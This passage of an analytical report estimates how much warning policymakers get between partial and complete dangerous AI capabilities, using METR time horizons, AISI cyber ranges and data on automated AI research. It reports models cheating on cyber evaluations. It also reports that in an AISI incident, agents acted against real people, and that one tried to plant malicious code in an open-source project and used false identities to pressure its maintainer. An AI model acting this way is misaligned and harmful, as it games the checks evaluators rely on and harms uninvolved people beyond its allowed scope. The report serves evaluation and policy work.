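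Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and the new model predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems even though some take people fifteen times as long. Raising the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although the formula counts both as 3.3 doublings. For a three-minute component and a 30-minute whole, the formula would predict a lead time of a year, but the actual lead time might be much shorter. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line, so the example that starts at one hour avoids this problem.

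### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a large existing codebase. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, performance also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

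SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source programs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that, in one study, maintainers of such programs rejected half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, for reasons including poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

If maintainers would reject half of a model's successful work on METR's tasks, whatever the task length, only 40% of its attempts would be acceptable at its 80% horizon. The acceptable share could never exceed 50%, so the model would have no 80% horizon for acceptable code. This probably exaggerates the difficulty in practice, since maintainers also reject work by people and often ask for corrections before accepting it. How much it matters that code is acceptable, and not just successful, depends on the danger. An attacker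 may need a program to work only once, whereas AI researchers have to build on the same code for months.

Other critics question what METR's tasks represent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had very few tasks between two and four hours long and that most of these came from cybersecurity contests. It argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on such contests. METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks by a third and doubled the number that take eight hours or more, but METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people on social media using the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a much broader conclusion than measurements of software tasks can support.

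In November 2026, METR added open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models remained weaker than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said that a fuller understanding would require much more work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate what models can do in real research. Matt Putz of METR acknowledged that tasks without easily checked answers are much harder to study and quantify.

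Slower growth in horizons on messy work affects lead times more than lower horizons do. If messiness cut the horizon by a factor of ten for both the component and the whole task, both dates would come later by the same amount and the interval between them would not change. If the doubling time is longer on messy work, the interval grows. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, an online discussion, quotes a guess by Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the 2025 paper, that ability on more realistic tasks will follow the seven-month trend. The lead time in the 20-hour example would then be 30 months instead of 16. It would be longer still if the component were clean and the whole task messy.

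### A forecast overtaken within weeks

Even a well-measured average rate can give a poor forecast of the next release. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By 5 March, she considered the forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

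The reason was Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, did not take the number literally. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. A rise from five hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings. With doubling times of 3.6 months and 131 days, that should have taken between four and a half and five and a half months, but it took about half as long. A government that had planned around the average doubling time would have lost two or three months of expected lead time in one model generation.

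Cotra's revised guess was that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026. The November horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, was well short of that and equal to the top of the January range. Measurement error may explain part of the difference. METR's rough correction for noise in the task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. Growth from there to 40 hours in nine months implies a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to the reported 3.6. Without the correction, the implied doubling time is more than five months.

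Cotra also argued that the formula may overstate the lead time for very long tasks, because they are easier to divide. People can rarely split the work of fixing a single bug, since each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long software project is easier to split, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign pieces of a much larger project to others. The formula puts a 2,000-hour project 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months, beyond an 80-hour task, but good enough division of labour could eliminate most of that lead time.

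Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because people on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. The lead time would then depend on how soon agents could do the planning.

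## Network attacks: from isolated challenges to complete intrusions

The dates are clearer for network attacks than for the other dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and made the tests harder as the models improved. It started with questions in a chat window and isolated challenges, then built simulated networks for models to take over.

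### Isolated challenges and cyber ranges

In an isolated challenge, also called a capture-the-flag task, evaluators hide a piece of data in a computer system that has a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the data. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. Even the expert challenges test specific skills in isolation.

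A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The model has to work out what is on the network, decide what to try, and use what it learns on one machine to reach the next. Real attacks can involve dozens of steps and take human experts days or weeks. A range therefore tests planning and recovery from mistakes as well as the skills needed for each step.

AISI's first two ranges leave out part of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Completing one of these ranges therefore counts as end-to-end success only for an attacker already inside a small, poorly protected network.

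The component scores may also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the hidden data by a shortcut has not shown the skill being tested, so if evaluators miss the cheating, they would date the start of the lead time too early.

### The Last Ones

The first of the two ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full control. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps.

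Models began to solve the hardest isolated challenges during the same period. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these challenges. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

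In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10.

AISI ran so few attempts that the rise from three completions to six could be chance, and Opus 4.6 might have completed the range if AISI had run more.

The average number of steps completed was a poor indicator of how close a complete run was, partly because the later steps take longer. The best attempt in the seven-model study completed 22 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours AISI estimated a human expert would need. If the model completed the steps in order, the first 22 would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. At that rate, a model halfway through the steps would have done a little under a third of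 the work.

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the later steps were harder for models too. If it had failed at a constant rate of about 5% per step, which would fit its average of 16 steps, about a third of its attempts would have got past step 22 and about a fifth would have finished. But none of its ten attempts finished, and no attempt in the seven-model study got past step 22. Some attempts may have stopped only because they ran out of tokens, though, since AISI found that more tokens kept improving the results.

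Extrapolating the step count would also have given a poor forecast. At the smaller budget, the average rose by 0.45 steps a month between August 2024 and February 2026. Going from Opus 4.6's average of 16 to Mythos Preview's 22 took two months, but would have taken 13 months at that rate.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The models of early 2026 were the first to complete any of the steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no attempt got past the third.

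Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking the equipment itself. A test of the industrial steps alone might have shown whether the model could already do them.

By May, the newer checkpoint had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. The change from no completions to three took about a month and did not require a new model. AISI pointed out that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of frontier capabilities. A government that reviews capabilities only when a developer announces a new model would miss a lead time of this kind.

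*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, gave a less favorable assessment of the models of that period. It tested frontier systems on its own set of ranges and found that they completed a fair share of realistic tasks but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed the less obvious points of attack and had trouble with long sequences of actions after the initial break-in, and their results varied greatly between runs. The date of end-to-end success therefore depends on the range as well as the threshold.

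### Zero Energy

Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones left open whether a model could break into a well-defended network, so AISI built a series of harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the kind of weak route that the designers of The Last Ones had planted.

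Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested between 10 and 13 November 2026, solved it in all 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

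The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper. Its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest solution took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed much less on isolated skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives average success rates for both models in three areas.

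| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

An evaluator who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would have known that it was strong on most of the components, but not that its successor would solve Zero Energy every time. The isolated tests may have barely measured the decisive ability. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier ranges.

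The move from complete failure to complete success took one model generation. AISI was using GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by July 2026 and had published results for GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, so it got access to the two models perhaps two months apart. AISI could hardly have observed the success much earlier, because if it began building Zero Energy after the April results, a five-month project would have ended in September at the earliest.

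AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One standard security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

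An error in the network's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The successful runs therefore give no evidence on whether the models could have completed that first stage.

Even so, AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI gives a model this rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

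Success against a network with active defenders has not yet been observed, so this case is still censored. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for avoiding detection, hardly better than its predecessor, and Zero Energy did little to test that skill because nobody was watching. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The lead time from the first completion of The Last Ones to beating active defenders is therefore at least seven months.

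### The lead times compared

The ranges give lead times from two months to 20, depending on the thresholds.

| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First few steps of The Last Ones (August 2024) | First complete run of The Last Ones (April 2026) | 20 months |
| First expert-level challenge solved (April 2025 at the earliest) | First complete run of The Last Ones (April 2026) | 12 months at most |
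| Half the steps of The Last Ones on average (February 2026) | First complete run of The Last Ones (April 2026) | 2 months |
| Half the steps of The Last Ones on average (February 2026) | The Last Ones completed in 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | 3 months |
| First reliable steps of Cooling Tower (February 2026) | First complete run of Cooling Tower (May 2026) | 3 months |
| First complete run of The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy solved in every finished run (November 2026 at the latest) | 7 months at most |

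Each figure could be wrong by some weeks, because the start dates for partial progress are the models' release dates, while most of the end dates are those of AISI's tests or reports. A government that had chosen the first expert-level solve as its trigger for a halt would have had up to a year's warning of a complete run. If the trigger had been completing half the steps on the range, it would have had two months. A trigger set at 73% success on expert-level challenges might have given no warning, because Mythos Preview reached that score and completed the range in the same round of tests.

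These figures can be compared with the time-horizon formula, which converts a ratio of task lengths into months. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones in its seven-model study and 20 hours in April 2026, a difference of about half a doubling. It also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for isolated cyber tasks from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

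At 4.7 months per doubling, the length of task that models can complete grows about sixfold in a year. The 12-month lead time therefore fits the formula if a human needs about 2.5 to 3.5 hours to complete the first expert-level challenge that a model solved. That is plausible, since the longest of AISI's isolated tasks takes 12 hours.

The formula is less accurate in predicting the time between completing half the steps and completing the whole range. If the first 16 steps represent a little under a third of the work, the whole range is 1.7 doublings longer than those steps, and the formula predicts a gap of eight months. A model completed the range after two months, and after three months a later version completed it in more than half of its attempts.

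Extrapolating from AISI's own time horizons also gives much too late a date. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 14-hour task is 5.7 doublings beyond that, and a 20-hour task is 6.2. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach 80% success on The Last Ones between late 2027 and early 2028. With the 8-month doubling time that AISI was using in November 2025, they would reach it in 2029.

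AISI has not published a success rate of 80% on The Last Ones. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which is harder, in all 12 attempts in November 2026, so a model had very probably reached 80% on The Last Ones by then, in about half the time predicted from the faster trend. One reason the prediction was too slow is that AISI measures time horizons with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded the earlier trend even with the smaller budget.

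Extrapolating from METR's time horizons would have given a better estimate of the date. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.3 months from there, it would have reached 14 hours in early March and 20 hours around mid-May. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones was 30% in April and 60% in May.

Some of that agreement is luck, since Opus 4.6's time horizon was very uncertain. METR's curve also gave Opus 4.6 itself a more than 40% chance of completing a 14-to-20-hour task, but all ten of its attempts failed.

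Results from a single model suggest that a task's length alone is a poor guide to its difficulty. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's isolated tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, it completed The Last Ones, which is not much longer than the longest of those tasks, in at most 6 of 10 attempts. Combining steps across a network seems to be harder for models than the extra hours would suggest, but they overcame most of that difficulty within a few months.

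### From ranges to real systems

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. In four cases Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

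AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

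In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the model from succeeding.

AISI's instructions contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world.

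The incident began a little over three months after AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. That interval is a weak measure of how fast capabilities grew, because breaking into a poorly secured system by basic means takes less skill than completing the range. Earlier models might have broken in too if testers had given them the same access. The interval also reflects how evaluators set up their tests. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledged that it had not reconsidered that judgment quickly enough. The attack on the open-source project was more ambitious, but it failed.

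Attacks by criminals and states are another possible end point. In early November 2026, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

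The lead time from the first completed range to this rise was about five months, and the public learned of the rise about two months after it began. However, the NCSC's description suggests that the attacks fell short of full autonomous intrusion. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

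People had also used AI in attacks before any model could complete a range alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an analysis of autonomous cyberattacks from November 2025 and an article on "AI-orchestrated hacking" from January 2026. Attackers who can supply the missing steps don't have to wait for end-to-end success, so their lead time can be negative.

Attackers without those skills depend more on what the models can do alone, and on whether they can get a model without safeguards. The NCSC named cheap, capable open-weight models and illegal resale of access to closed ones as causes of the autumn rise. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step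 simulated corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that complete intrusions into weakly defended networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. Mythos Preview had first completed such an intrusion only three months earlier.

Open models usually take somewhat longer to match closed ones. In July, AISI found that leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Mythos 5, from June, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model whose weights were published in November. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, but neither completed AISI's hardest range.

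If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so a halt would have to take effect before then to prevent that capability from becoming publicly available.

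## AI research: from delegated tasks to whole projects

Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it could make all other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. If AI systems could do the work of a developer's research staff, they could build better models, which could then do the next round of research faster. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own progress, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that safety work may not keep pace with capabilities.

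### The parts of a research project

OpenAI divides AI research into six phases, following a scheme from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing the method, building the code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mostly to write code. By August they used agents more in every phase, notably for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. That small share may understate planning's importance, since deciding which experiment to run next can take a single sentence.

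A failure in any phase can hold up the whole process. In this respect AI research fits the bottleneck model, in which one missing skill keeps success on the whole task at zero. But a developer employs people who have the missing skills, so the developer benefits from AI long before AI can do everything. If agents did half of the work on a project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take about half as long. If agents did 90%, it would take about a tenth as long.

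AI research therefore has two possible end points. The earlier one is a large acceleration of progress while people still direct the work. The later one is full automation, when AI systems can carry out whole projects without people, from choosing the question to producing the finished model.

### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to agents. In October 2026, agents needed no human intervention to finish 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

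Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If the two results were independent, agents would complete both tasks without help in about 20% of projects that needed one of each.

OpenAI's September analysis used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which makes the success rate too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting all the successes would give more than twice the number completed without help. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October.

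A more serious problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, they may delegate more of it, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring tasks, of which agents complete 79% successfully, and inference-code tasks, of which they complete 25%. Increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47%. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

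The bias can also run the other way, because people give harder work to agents they trust. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, covers people who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through personal accounts. The share who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this bias, since two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could remove it by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

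Fitting METR's logistic curve to the midpoints of the two length bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, also gives a rough estimate of the time horizon on real research work. The table shows the results.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

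Each curve is based on only two points, and most of these lengths lie outside the two bands. Still, the pattern suggests that agents improved much faster on long tasks they finish occasionally than on short tasks they finish reliably, so a single doubling time would not describe both.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows human help. A month later, agents still failed to finish about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

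### Complete studies

A delegated task is usually only one part of a study. AstaBench, a collection of tests for scientific agents, includes hard tasks that each require a complete study in AI or language processing. The agent receives a hypothesis, the comparisons to make and the measurements to use. It must then obtain the data, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and write a report. An AI judge checks the study against a list of requirements, 12.7 on average, and counts each one as met only if the report, code and output files together support it.

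The first results showed a wide gap between completing steps and completing whole studies. Agents met up to about 70% of the requirements, but the best completed only 3% of the studies and most completed none, according to *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The September 2026 paper also reports results for Qiushi Engine, a newer system that the team built at Zhejiang University and ran on a DeepSeek model. It met 82% of the requirements and completed 4 of 40 studies (10%). Each study took almost ten hours and cost about $15.

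Both results are close to the pⁿ model's predictions of 1% of studies completed at the earlier score and 8% at the later one. To complete half of the studies, an agent would have to meet about 95% of the requirements, which means cutting its error rate from 18% to 5%, or by 1.8 halvings. The error rate fell from 30% to 18%, or by 0.7 halvings, in the year or so between the first results and Qiushi Engine's. At that pace, agents would complete half of the studies in roughly another two and a half years.

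That estimate may well be too long for frontier systems, since Qiushi Engine did not run on a leading closed model. Some of its failures also had little to do with research skill. A few studies needed outside models or data that it might be unable to load, and one missing model could make it fail several requirements at once. But it also left out work that a careful researcher would do, such as repeating an experiment or removing one part of a method to see whether the rest still works.

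Even an agent that completed every AstaBench study would not have automated research, because the benchmark supplies the question.

### Choosing questions and judging results

Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks that METR added to its tests in November 2026. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If judgement is a bottleneck, the complete failure on the first task does not show how far models are from succeeding.

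Training may explain part of the weakness. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. But it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other areas.

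METR saw a similar contrast with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. The tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of its abilities. On an open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

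In September, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. By then METR also depended more on Anthropic for evidence. Its assessment of the previous version, published on 1 September, relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, along with a few tests METR ran itself.

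OpenAI's staff have also criticised agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When OpenAI interviewed them about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited the ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The interviews are only anecdotal, but they suggest that agents began to contribute to the choice of ideas with GPT-6.2 Astra.

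### Acceleration before full automation

AI may already have greatly accelerated research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

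Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

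Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If this 26% had taken no human time and the rest had taken as long as before, output per researcher would have risen by about 35%. METR's estimate is larger, which suggests that Claude also sped up work that people led.

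Counts of activity are weaker evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed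 with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised the company's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

For this end point, success on half-day tasks may give no warning. A government waiting for OpenAI's agents to finish half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would still have been waiting in October, when Anthropic may already have been progressing at twice its earlier rate. The comparison is imperfect because it involves two companies.

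Figures from Anthropic alone allow a slightly longer lead time. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore passed 50% after November 2025. If Anthropic crossed its threshold by early November 2026, the lead time was a year at most. It could be much shorter or even negative, because METR's estimate is an average over the period since October 2025 and does not show when the pace doubled.

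### Benchmark horizons and real-work horizons

Reliable automation may take much longer than acceleration. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on how agents perform inside the companies with the METR time horizons implied by the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' preference for clear-cut tasks that can be graded automatically.

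The ratio can be converted into a lead time between one model's success on benchmark tasks of a given length and a later model's reaching the same success rate on real tasks of that length. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months if real-work horizons double every 3.6 months. Google's factor of 41 gives 19 months. Naam argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from benchmark trends, and that the gap is therefore widening. Slower growth would lengthen the lead time considerably.

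| Doubling time of the real-work horizon | Where the rate comes from | Time to grow 33-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's tasks, November 2026 | 18 months |
| 5 months | OpenAI's delegated tasks at 50% success | 25 months |
| 7 months | METR's tasks since 2019 | 35 months |
| 19 months | OpenAI's delegated tasks at 80% success | almost 8 years |

The last row extends an estimate from seven months of data by almost eight years, so it is hardly a forecast.

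One of the three objections Naam's essay takes up is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the comparison. For 1 September 2026, Naam derives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's real-work horizon of about 12 minutes. But the rough estimate from METR's November results is only about four hours, for GPT-6 Astra. That is 20 times the real-work horizon, or 4.3 doublings, which would take about 16 months at METR's November rate.

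Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures. Claude's 76% success rate on hard coding tasks covers only coding, so it is not enough to establish whether Anthropic is far ahead.

The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, for instance because the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 15% of their requests were impossible, agents would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, this would make the measured 80% horizon almost six times shorter, which accounts for about half of the five doublings. The remaining gap would close in about nine months at METR's November rate. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, agents would have no 80% horizon, however capable they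 became.

Impossible tasks could also explain part of the slow growth at 80% success in OpenAI's delegated tasks, because the fitted curve assumes that success approaches 100% on very short tasks. OpenAI could test this by having skilled researchers attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

### How soon full automation could come

Nobody has publicly observed the full automation of AI research, so the lead time in this case is censored. OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months after it announced the research intern. That system would still work under human supervision, so it would not necessarily amount to full automation.

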